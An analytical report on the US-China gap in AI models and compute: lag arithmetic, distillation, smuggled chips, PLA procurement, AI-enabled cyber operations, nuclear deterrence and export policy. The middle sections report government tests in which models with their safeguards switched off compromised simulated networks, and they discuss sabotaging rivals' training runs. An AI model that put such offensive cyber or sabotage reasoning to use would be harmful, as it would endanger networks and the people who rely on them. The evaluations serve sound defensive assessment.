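Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much a model's standing can vary by task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best public American models at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, found that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another task,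 K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in about 20. The agencies ran only some of their usual tests for this preliminary assessment.

All these measurements leave out models that labs have not released. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American labs keep their best models in-house for four months and Chinese labs keep theirs for one, the real gap is three months longer than the public one. None of the tests measures how well a model does a job that lasts for weeks. PortBench comes closest to real work, and the Chinese models do badly on it.

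### How short a gap the chips predict

Inverting the lag formula gives the advantage in effective compute that a given lag implies. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a lag of T years implies that the leader has g^T times as much effective compute as the rival.

| Lag | Implied ratio if g = 10 | Implied ratio if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 3.1 |
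| 7 months | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| 8 months | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| 14 months | 15 | 53 |

At a g of 30, which combines Epoch AI's central estimates, the average lag of seven months implies a compute ratio of 7.3, almost exactly the 72 to 10 ratio in chip shipments. The difference in chips would then account for the lag, because a sevenfold lead amounts to only seven months when progress is that fast. At a g of 10, the same lag implies a ratio of 3.8, so Chinese compute would have to be about twice as effective as the chip count suggests.

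The match may be a coincidence, since g is so uncertain. It also compares countries, while individual labs build the models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. If those two spent equal amounts, Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much as each. For that ratio, the formula predicts a lag of at least 11 months if g is 30, or 16 months if g is 10. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only six months behind, so Z.ai seems to have got about four to six times as much from its budget as the formula predicts.

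So the logarithm explains most of the surprise when we compare countries, but it leaves a factor of four or more unexplained when we compare labs.

### Chips that the usual counts miss

Some of that factor may come from chips that outsiders don't know about. Smuggled and rented chips make up roughly half of the compute Chinese companies use. An analyst who leaves them out therefore doubles the apparent ratio and, at a g of 10, overestimates the lag by 3.6 months.

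The effect could be larger for a single lab, because developing one model takes few chips compared with a country's total. Cunningham estimates that a training run like Kimi K3's would take about 50 days on 5,000 Nvidia GB300s. If the final run is a fifth of the project's computation, the whole project would take about 250 days on the same chips. Tencent's rental deal in Japan alone covers 15,000 chips of that generation.

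The disputed filings about Moonshot's rented Nvidia servers suggest it may have had such a supply, though nobody has shown which chips trained K3. If the filings are right, Moonshot's success is partly evidence that the controls are leaky.

DeepSeek's R1, which unsettled stock markets in January 2025, is the best-known case of a lab seeming to manage without many chips. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model it resembled. By Raschka's measure, R1 came out 130 days behind the American frontier. But DeepSeek probably still had Nvidia chips from before the 2023 restrictions, so R1 is evidence of what a very good lab could do with a modest stock of good chips, not of what it could do once that stock was too small or too old. DeepSeek later failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips, which suggests that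 its stock of Nvidia chips mattered.

Pooling chips is a less likely explanation. If China had put most of its chips into one project, that project should have pulled ahead of the country's other labs. Instead, different Chinese labs have taken the lead. DeepSeek's V4 Pro led CAISI's tests in the spring, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, and Kimi K3 overtook it a month later. Having three labs within a few months of each other suggests that there is no single national project, though local governments or cloud companies may still favour some labs over others.

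### How much distillation saves

Distillation saves compute because the stronger model's developer had to use a lot of compute to find good ways of answering by trial and error, while the copying lab can learn them from examples.

Epoch AI's evidence comes partly from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers. The results depend heavily on the subject.

| Model | Active weights | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
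|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the source of the answers | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium model has a fifth of R1's active weights and nearly matches it in mathematics, but scores a third lower in science. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed several-fold in science and more than a hundredfold in mathematics. The saving is smaller across a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation saved in this case, and guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" without closing it.

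A threefold saving would shorten the lag by six months if g is 10, or by four months if g is 30. It would explain most of the remaining factor for a lab like Z.ai.

Chinese labs have probably had the opportunity to use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic accuses three competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, also credits distillation with the last and most expensive stretch of improvement, but not with the strong base models that Chinese labs started from.

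Distillation has limits that can be used to test for it. A model trained mainly on another's answers should do worst on tasks where those answers don't help, and it should not overtake its source. The poor results on private tests fit the first prediction, but they would also fit a lab that had tuned its model to well-known benchmarks. The second prediction has held so far at the national level, because an American model has led Epoch AI's index at every point since 2023.

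Events in the autumn of 2026 offered a rough test of whether Chinese labs depend on distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), the Chinese commentator She Zongming describes how three US security agencies acted against distillation, Anthropic strengthened its defences and OpenAI published its first report on countermeasures. Chinese labs then went more than two months without a flagship release that drew much attention, and critics concluded that the labs had lost access to the models they were distilling. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which She Zongming takes as proof that Chinese models do not depend on distillation. Moonshot credits new designs for K3, including a different method of adjusting weights during training and a way for the model to refer back to earlier text that takes less computation.

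Some of the evidence supports Moonshot. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so the lag shrank after the crackdown. K3.1 Pro appeared only 52 days after Fable 5.1, the model it matched, which left little time to gather that model's answers, train on them and test the result. The lull was also less complete than She Zongming suggests, because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in the middle of it.

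But Moonshot could have used answers it had collected from earlier models before the crackdown. It also did not need a new base model. The new version builds on K3 and differs mainly in having much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If the defences work, the effect should be clearer in the next generation of Chinese models than in an update to the last one.

### Doing more with fewer chips

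A shortage of compute gives engineers a reason to be efficient. DeepSeek developed MLA, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already read, so that serving each user takes less memory. It also developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model by comparing several of its own answers to one question, without a second large network to judge them. Epoch AI adds that a lab with small training runs can take more risks on unusual designs, because a failed run wastes less compute.

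An efficient method shortens the lag only if the rival benefits more than the leader. DeepSeek published both of these methods, so American labs can use them too. If they do, both sides' effective compute rises by the same factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. Epoch AI thinks labs with plenty of compute probably innovate faster overall, because they can run more experiments and pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

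Chinese labs can also copy American research, often quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But even if a lab learns of a method on the day a rival's model appears, it still has to train its own model, which might take three months, and work out the details that the rival kept secret. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying had not removed their need to do research.

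Post-training is a newer source of efficiency that suits a lab with partial access to chips. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as writing of the model that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and K3.1 Pro uses the same base as K3, so two of China's best models of 2026 needed no new pre-training run. Because post-training resembles inference, a lab can spread the work over chips that are too slow or too scattered for pre-training.

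The gap may not stay this small. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will pull ahead by training their models continuously on user feedback. A lab can do that only if it has many users and enough chips to serve them.

### Whether compute matters less than its advocates claim

Perhaps the gap is short because chips were never as important as Anthropic and others believe. The record of American companies gives this some support. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Yet Amazon designs its own AI chips and can buy as many of Nvidia's as it can afford. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, and notes that the models with the most training compute are not always the best.

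These cases show that a company can waste compute or decline to use it. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small part of its capacity. The cases do not show that a lab can stay at the frontier without compute. No Chinese lab has led Epoch AI's index since the comparison began in 2023.

Chinese developers say they need more chips, as MiniMax's founder did in December 2026. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, said earlier that year that the gap between Chinese and American AI might be "actually widening". Founders have reasons to complain about chips, since a shortage excuses disappointing results and may attract state support. But Z.ai has been listed since January 2026, and talk of a widening gap doesn't help its share price. Chinese labs also prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, and Epoch AI expects this to continue for at least the next few years.

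The trend is harder to explain if compute is decisive. The American lead in installed chips seems to have grown in 2025 and 2026, but the gap between models has not clearly widened. UK AISI's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity even fell, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". One possible reason is that the chips a company installs this year will train next year's models. If the gap is still 4–7 months at the end of 2027, this delay will no longer explain it.

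### Why the gap cannot identify its cause

Suppose the leader's lab has R times as much hardware as the rival's, and the rival gets s times as much out of each chip, thanks to skill, copying and distillation together. The lag T then satisfies

g^T = R / s

Analysts can measure T, but they know R poorly because it includes hidden chips, they can only guess at s, and g is uncertain by a factor of several. A seven-month lag is compatible with very different values of R and s, as the table shows for g = 10.

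| Hardware ratio (R) | Extra work per chip (s) | Lag now | Lag if the rival lost its extra efficiency | Lag if the hardware ratio doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | None | 7 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| 10 | 2.6-fold | 7 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 20 | 5.2-fold | 7 months | 16 months | 11 months |

An observer who sees only the models cannot tell which row is correct. In the first row, the rival has many more chips than outsiders think, and a crackdown on distillation would achieve nothing. In the last row, it has very few chips, and distillation might be worth up to nine months.

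The last column is the same in every row because, if the formula is right, doubling the hardware ratio adds 3.6 months whatever the cause of the present gap. If hardware matters less than the formula assumes, doubling adds less. A short gap is therefore not evidence that chip controls are useless, though people often cite it that way. It is equally weak evidence for Anthropic's view that closing the channels would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the first row, even a 12-month lead would require the hardware ratio to rise from 3.8 to 10.

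### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

The most informative comparison would follow one lab through a change in its chip supply, since its staff and methods stay much the same. For example, DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei's chips, but the change involved unfamiliar software as well as weaker hardware. Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning on K3.1 Pro than on K3, and its lag fell by a month. However, it rebuilt its training software at the same time and has not said how much compute it added.

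A better test will be possible after 17 February 2027, the licensing deadline for the South-East Asian data centres that Alibaba and ByteDance use. Analysts could compare these two companies with Chinese labs that keep their chips at home, before and after that date. If rented chips explain the short gap, Alibaba and ByteDance should fall behind the other Chinese labs as well as the Americans. If distillation explains it, the gap with the Americans should change by a similar amount for all the Chinese labs. The comparison would fail if officials granted most of the licences or if the two companies moved their work to data centres in the United States.

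Labs outside China with little money offer another check. Epoch AI describes France's Mistral as relatively short of compute, but Mistral can buy any chip it can pay for. If Chinese labs do better than Western labs with the same budget, hidden chips, distillation or skill must be helping them. A new private test would help distinguish distillation from the other two, because chips and skill should raise scores on it much more than copied answers would.

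The effect of a chip shortage may be clearest in services that use a lot of inference, because a sevenfold shortage should cut the number of users that Chinese companies can serve to about a seventh, other things being equal. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This early evidence seems to contradict the prediction, but anyone can run an open-weight model, so American data centres may have done much of that work on American chips. Epoch AI also points out that most of Claude's users never go through OpenRouter. A better measure would be the amount of text that Chinese companies generate on chips they own or rent, together with the prices they charge and the limits they place on heavy users. Moonshot's price for K3.1 Pro doesn't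 clearly suggest either scarcity or abundance, since it is the same as OpenAI's for GPT-6.1 Sol and half of Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5.

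## Does military advantage depend on having more compute?

Armed forces use particular AI systems rather than a country's whole stock of chips. Their uses of AI range from a small model inside a drone to research programmes that could fill the largest data centres. The table sorts the main uses by the hardware they need.

| Military use | Hardware it takes | Does partial access shut the rival out? |
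|---|---|---|
| Small models on weapons and sensors | One small chip per weapon | No |
| Planning and intelligence work | One server or a modest cluster | No |
| Cyber operations with the best models | A frontier training run, then a few chips per attack | Only until it trains, copies or steals a comparable model |
| AI-driven weapons research | Very large numbers of chips for years | No, but it works more slowly |

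### Weapons, sensors and headquarters

A drone that finds its own target has to run its model on board, because an enemy can jam its link to a data centre. The drone also has little weight and power to spare, so the model has to be small. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips* describes a request for one of Nvidia's Jetson modules, a computer small enough to fit in a 33-pound robotic dog.

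Older weapons need even less computing power. In the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won't affect PLA immediately*, an analyst at a Beijing think tank said that weapons in service with China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) ran mostly on 45- and 28-nanometre chips, which were introduced between about 2007 and 2011 and which Chinese factories can make. The claim is plausible because weapons stay in service for decades, though a Chinese analyst has reason to play down American controls. Large data centres still help to train the small models used in drones, but the size of a drone force depends much more on factories.

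Planning and intelligence work takes only a little more computing power. Neowin reports that Chinese military buyers asked for at least eight H20s to run the full version of DeepSeek's R1. The model's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so they just fit in the 768 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H20s. An H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so the whole server counts as about 1.2 H100e, but it could give a headquarters one of the best Chinese models of early 2025.

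### What Chinese military buyers ask for

The most detailed public evidence comes from procurement notices. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on thousands of AI-related notices that the PLA published over three years. The paper describes two ways in which American chips help the PLA, which uses Chinese models that companies trained on those chips and also tries to buy the chips itself.

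The requests for models cover a wide range of work. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison, and another wanted one to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training ground that could work with DeepSeek and other models and carry out "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

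The requests for hardware are small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights and a Qwen model with 32 billion. At two bytes per weight, the larger model fits on two H100s, so sixteen could run eight copies. In July 2024 a unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Those core-hours equal about 1,100 processor cores running for a year.

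*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) reports similar purchases, based on an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government records for the business-intelligence company WireScreen. Costello identified 374 companies in the trade, including shell companies and firms that rent out computing power, and found that American chips were disguised in some records as parts of "domestic" servers. The controls caused shortages and friction but did not stop the purchases.

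C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* is relevant to the same argument, but it is weaker evidence about the military. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Its published examples mostly have indirect links to the military. Shanghai Maritime University, for instance, wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. The university's link to the military is that it has supplied a design institute owned by a state shipbuilder that also makes weapons.

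Nvidia argues that such quantities are too small to matter. According to Tom's Hardware, a company spokesman told the *New York Times* that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips. That is a good reason to doubt that the PLA is training frontier models on these chips, but it doesn't apply to running a finished model, which many of the notices describe. Jensen Huang has also said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many of the notices do require domestic technology, but others name Nvidia products.

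Keeping chips from these buyers would be hard. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026. If there were 1,000 requests for sixteen H100s each, they would total 16,000 chips, or 2.4 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. Enforcement would have to stop more than 97 per cent of the smuggling before the remaining supply fell below that demand, and China could still give the PLA priority for its other chips. The true demand may be larger because public notices leave out secret purchases, but McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot judge its scale.

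The better case for controls concerns the models. Private companies, not the government, develop China's best AI, and the PLA adopts it, so slowing those companies should also slow the PLA. But several of the notices are for small models or ones well behind the frontier, and delaying China's next frontier model doesn't affect the models the PLA already has.

### Cyber operations

Breaking into well-defended networks requires a frontier model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help. The network had stronger security than earlier tests and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

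| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real defender would have had a median of 15 hours to notice the intruder.

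The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, enough to rent fewer than four H100s if each costs $3 an hour. The model probably needs a bigger machine than that to hold its weights, but one machine can serve many runs at once. On these assumptions, a country with 1,000 H100e to spare could carry out about 275 such attacks at the same time. A shortage of inference chips would therefore hardly limit a rival that had the model.

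Training the model takes the most compute. OpenAI first had to train at frontier scale, and the largest American runs were already using the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips in 2025. A rival with partial access to chips can't gain a new cyber capability until one of its labs can train a comparable model, or until it copies or steals the leader's.

Chinese labs have recently followed American ones after short delays. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July, about three months later, UK AISI and CAISI found that China's Kimi K3 could also complete it, though in only one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models.

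Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer, and UK AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, on three new networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42. Moonshot has published the weights, so anyone, including a PLA unit, can run the model on their own servers.

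### Weapons research

A country might also use AI systems as scientists and engineers, to design better missiles, sensors or materials. Some of this work needs few chips. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted them for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, which can help engineers estimate how visible an aircraft is to radar and heat sensors. But a government that wanted to use hundreds of thousands of AI systems as researchers would need an enormous number of chips, and the compute ratio matters more for this than for any other military use.

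Even so, the leader's advantage in finished weapons would be smaller than the ratio. Suppose a project takes the rival D years of design, which AI can speed up, and B years of building and testing, which it cannot. If the leader has R times as many AI researchers and the design work divides perfectly among them, the leader needs

D / R + B

years. With five years of each, the rival takes 10 years. A leader with three times the compute takes 6.7 years, one with six times takes 5.8, and one with 31 times takes 5.2. The first few multiples of compute save years, and the rest save only months. More compute would help more if simulations could replace physical tests, because B would then shrink too.

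In this example, a rival that cuts the leader's compute advantage from 31 times to 6 times gains only eight months on the leader. Its access to chips makes little difference until it has nearly as much compute as the leader. Partial access therefore leaves the rival at a serious disadvantage in large-scale weapons research, though the effect takes years to show up in deployed weapons.

### How a lead of months could be decisive

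The best argument that a short lead matters is that its effects can outlast it. If only one country has a model that can break into hardened networks, it can enter its rival's military and industrial systems during the lead and leave hidden ways back in. A four-month lead is about 2,900 hours, enough for one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out 190 median-length attacks in a row, and the leader could run thousands of copies. The rival's model might arrive too late to undo the damage.

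The leader could also use the time for defence, by finding and repairing flaws in its own networks before anyone else can exploit them. This benefit doesn't require attacking anybody, and it lasts after the rival catches up.

Having more AI systems could decide a war even if both sides had equally good models. With six times the compute, the leader could analyze six times as many satellite images or test six times as many plans, if it devoted the same share of its chips to the work as its rival did. A short lead may also grow into a long one if AI research compounds for the leader alone. Under the assumptions used earlier for a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute, a gap of 7 months grows to 31 months in two years. A rival only slightly behind today might then have good reason to fear that it will never catch up.

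So far there is little public evidence that having more compute gives a decisive military advantage. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Spies try to stay hidden, so the lack of a visible rise is weak evidence that governments are not using the new models.

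### Slow adoption and theft

A better model gives an army no advantage until the army uses it. If the leader's model is T months ahead, the leader's forces take a months to put a model to use and the rival's take b months, the lead in the field is

T + b − a

If a country has a seven-month lead in models but its military takes 24 months to adopt a new one, it is only one month ahead in deployed models of a rival that takes 18 months, and five months behind a rival that takes 12. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, doubling the compute ratio adds 3.6 months to the lead in models, and an army could gain as much by cutting four months from its procurement time.

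The Chinese notices suggest that the PLA at least asks for new models quickly. The Anhui unit published its request in March 2025, about two months after R1 made DeepSeek famous. But the request doesn't show that the unit got a working system, and American forces may be just as quick. Adoption matters least in cyber operations, where a small team can start using a model without building new weapons, and most for ships, aircraft and missiles.

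A rival could end a lead in models overnight by stealing the weights, because it would not have to train the model itself. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that a breach at OpenAI in 2023 exposed internal details of its AI development, though as far as is known, no model weights. A stolen model would be most useful for cyber operations, since those need few chips. It would be much less useful to a rival that wanted to run as many AI researchers as the leader, because the rival would still lack the chips.

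### Nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons can lose a contest in AI and still be able to destroy the winner's cities. To overcome that, the leader would need to be almost certain of destroying or disabling every weapon. Suppose the rival has N warheads and each survives an attack with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If an attack has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, there is still a 45 per cent chance that at least one survives. To bring that chance below 1 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.998 per cent chance of destroying each warhead.

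More compute does not by itself make an attacker certain that it can destroy a rival's nuclear forces. AI might help find submarines and mobile launchers, but the attacker would also need sensors to watch them and weapons to hit them, and the rival could respond by hiding its forces better or building more warheads.

This calculation assumes that the warheads survive or fail independently, but a cyberattack on the rival's command system could disable many of them at once. A model that breaks into hardened networks therefore matters more to nuclear deterrence than a larger number of AI systems would. A simulated company network is a poor stand-in for a nuclear command system, which governments can isolate from other networks and back up with simpler equipment. Still, a rival that merely suspects such an attack is possible may put its weapons on higher alert, which makes an accidental war more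 likely.

Nuclear weapons also deter only some uses of power. A government would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over stolen files or a lost export market, so a country that leads in AI could still gain a lot without threatening its rival's survival.

### Sabotage as an answer to a lead in compute

A rival that cannot match the leader's compute might try to damage it. The central argument of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then physically attack data centres if those failed. Because each side could do this to the other, the paper predicts a form of deterrence that it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction".

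If rivals are willing to attack an AI project that threatens to give one state a decisive military advantage, extra compute cannot safely secure that advantage. A huge data centre is also hard to hide and easy to attack, so concentrating chips for a training run of record size makes the project more vulnerable.

Under the lag formula, a rival would have to destroy roughly 74 per cent of the leading project's compute to cancel a seven-month lead if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and roughly 86 per cent if it grows thirtyfold. Corrupting a training run at the right moment could cause a similar delay with less destruction. Neither attack would remove a finished model, since the leader can keep copies elsewhere.

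Deterrence also requires the rival to know when the leader is nearing a dangerous capability. That may be difficult if the leader makes its gains through algorithms or spreads the work over many sites. The leader must believe that the rival would attack, even though bombing a data centre could start a war. And the rival has to act before its opportunity passes, which encourages it to attack early and with poor information. Nuclear deterrence is more stable in this respect, because a country that can retaliate after being struck has less reason to strike first.

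AI models are getting better at hacking, which probably makes covert sabotage easier. Chinese labs seem to get comparable models within months, so a rival that is still behind could have the tools to interfere with the leader's training. The leader can use its own, better models to protect its data centres, but it has to protect all of them all the time.

### What a temporary lead has to deliver

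Even a real lead may not be worth what a government gives up for it. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that weakening AI regulation to win a race makes sense only if the lead lasts, if regulation slows developers down, and if the security gains from reaching the frontier first are larger than the new dangers of rushing. The first and third conditions apply equally to arguments about compute.

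On the first condition, Abiri points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking by users fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Abiri's other figures are less convincing. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but the best models were already close to the highest score they could get.

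The third condition is harder for advocates of a compute lead, who must say what the leader would do in the months before its rival caught up and why the rival could not undo it afterwards. The most concrete answer is that the leader would repair its own networks. Testing 100,000 networks once, at the median cost in the UK test, would cost about $17 million, a trivial sum for a government. But people still have to install the repairs without breaking the systems they protect. Martin reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If that is what holds defenders back, more chips will do little to help them finish in time.

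## What happens to a rival's access when the policy changes?

When a policy closes one route to chips, buyers can switch to another. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips may pay a smuggler or buy from Huawei. When Washington approves a sale, the Chinese government may still block it. Analysts who test whether a lead in computing power survives usually add or subtract one route and hold the others fixed, so they can get China's total wrong even when their starting counts are right.

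### How much of a closed route comes back

Suppose a new rule closes a route that supplied x chips, and buyers replace a fraction s of them through other routes. The net loss is

x(1 − s)

The effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips depends on how much of the lost compute China can replace. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100e. This example assumes that those chips belong to companies outside the United States and that the rule ends all the rentals. If nothing replaces them, the ratio of American to Chinese compute, on the figures for the end of 2025, rises from 5.8 to 8.9. If smugglers and Chinese factories make up half the loss (s = 0.5), China loses 500,000 H100e and the ratio rises only to 7.0. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the rule adds two months to China's lag if nothing is replaced and one month if half is.

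The value of s depends on how long buyers have had to adjust. A smuggler can respond within weeks, but a memory factory takes years to build, so a rule may reduce a rival's access sharply at first and much less a decade later.

The same fraction, s, applies when a government opens a lawful route to chips. If lawful chips displace smuggled or Chinese-made ones, x new chips add only x(1 − s) to the total. In the Institute for Progress's H200 scenarios, lawful sales don't change smuggling or Chinese production, so s is zero.

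### The H200 as a test of forecasts

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American companies could sell the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips first pass through the United States, where the government collects the fee as a tariff.

The rule the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2026 covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It limits China to half of what American buyers have received and requires exporters to certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau,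 argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that the cap allowed between 817,000 and one million chips. Chinese buyers had already ordered more than two million. An analyst looking only at American policy and Chinese demand would have expected the H200 to become China's main source of new compute.

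In a forecast for 2026 in the newsletter The Substrate, Erich Grunewald estimated that China would add 320,000 B300-equivalents of compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally acquired H200s to supply about 60 per cent of it, but gave about a 10 per cent chance that almost none of these would arrive.

The table converts his forecast into H100e. The low figures count each B300 as 2.5 H100s, based on its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic, and the high figures count it as 3.8, based on its advantage in TPP.

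| Source of new chips | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful H200s | 480,000–730,000 | About 40,000 by November |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000–300,000 | 880,000 (Epoch AI's estimate for the year) |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | 120,000–180,000 | No estimate for 2026; Epoch AI put smuggling at 480,000 in 2025 |
| Total | 800,000–1.2 million | 1.4 million if smuggling stayed at its 2025 level |

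The 40,000 is Grunewald's own estimate from November 2026, and is 5 to 8 per cent of the number he had expected for the year. He had given this outcome a 10 per cent chance, so one miss does not show that his forecast was badly calibrated. But anyone who based a policy on his central estimate would have overestimated the largest source of chips more than tenfold.

The total may nevertheless have exceeded his central estimate, though within his interval, because Huawei seems to have made far more than he expected. The comparison is rough because different teams produced the figures. It is also not good evidence of substitution, because Huawei announced the 950PR, which supplies much of the extra computing power, in September 2025, three months before Trump allowed H200 sales to China.

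Grunewald also notes a flaw in his model, which tied smuggling to the rest of China's supply, so simulated smuggling fell when simulated imports did. If smuggled chips always equalled 18 per cent of all other chips (the forecast's 15 per cent divided by the remaining 85), losing 100,000 lawful chips would reduce China's supply by 118,000, and s would be −0.18. But a shortage of lawful chips should give buyers more reason to smuggle, so the model made the scenario without imports look worse for China than it was likely to be.

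### Beijing's restrictions

A lawful import needs a buyer, an American licence and China's permission, so the flow cannot exceed the smallest of the three:

lawful imports ≤ min(orders, American limit, Chinese limit)

Orders exceeded two million chips, and the American limit was somewhat under a million. China's limit was far lower. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that in July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors for inference.

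When Washington published the rule, Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, already mentioned that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the chip. In early March Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing, then said within weeks that it was starting again.

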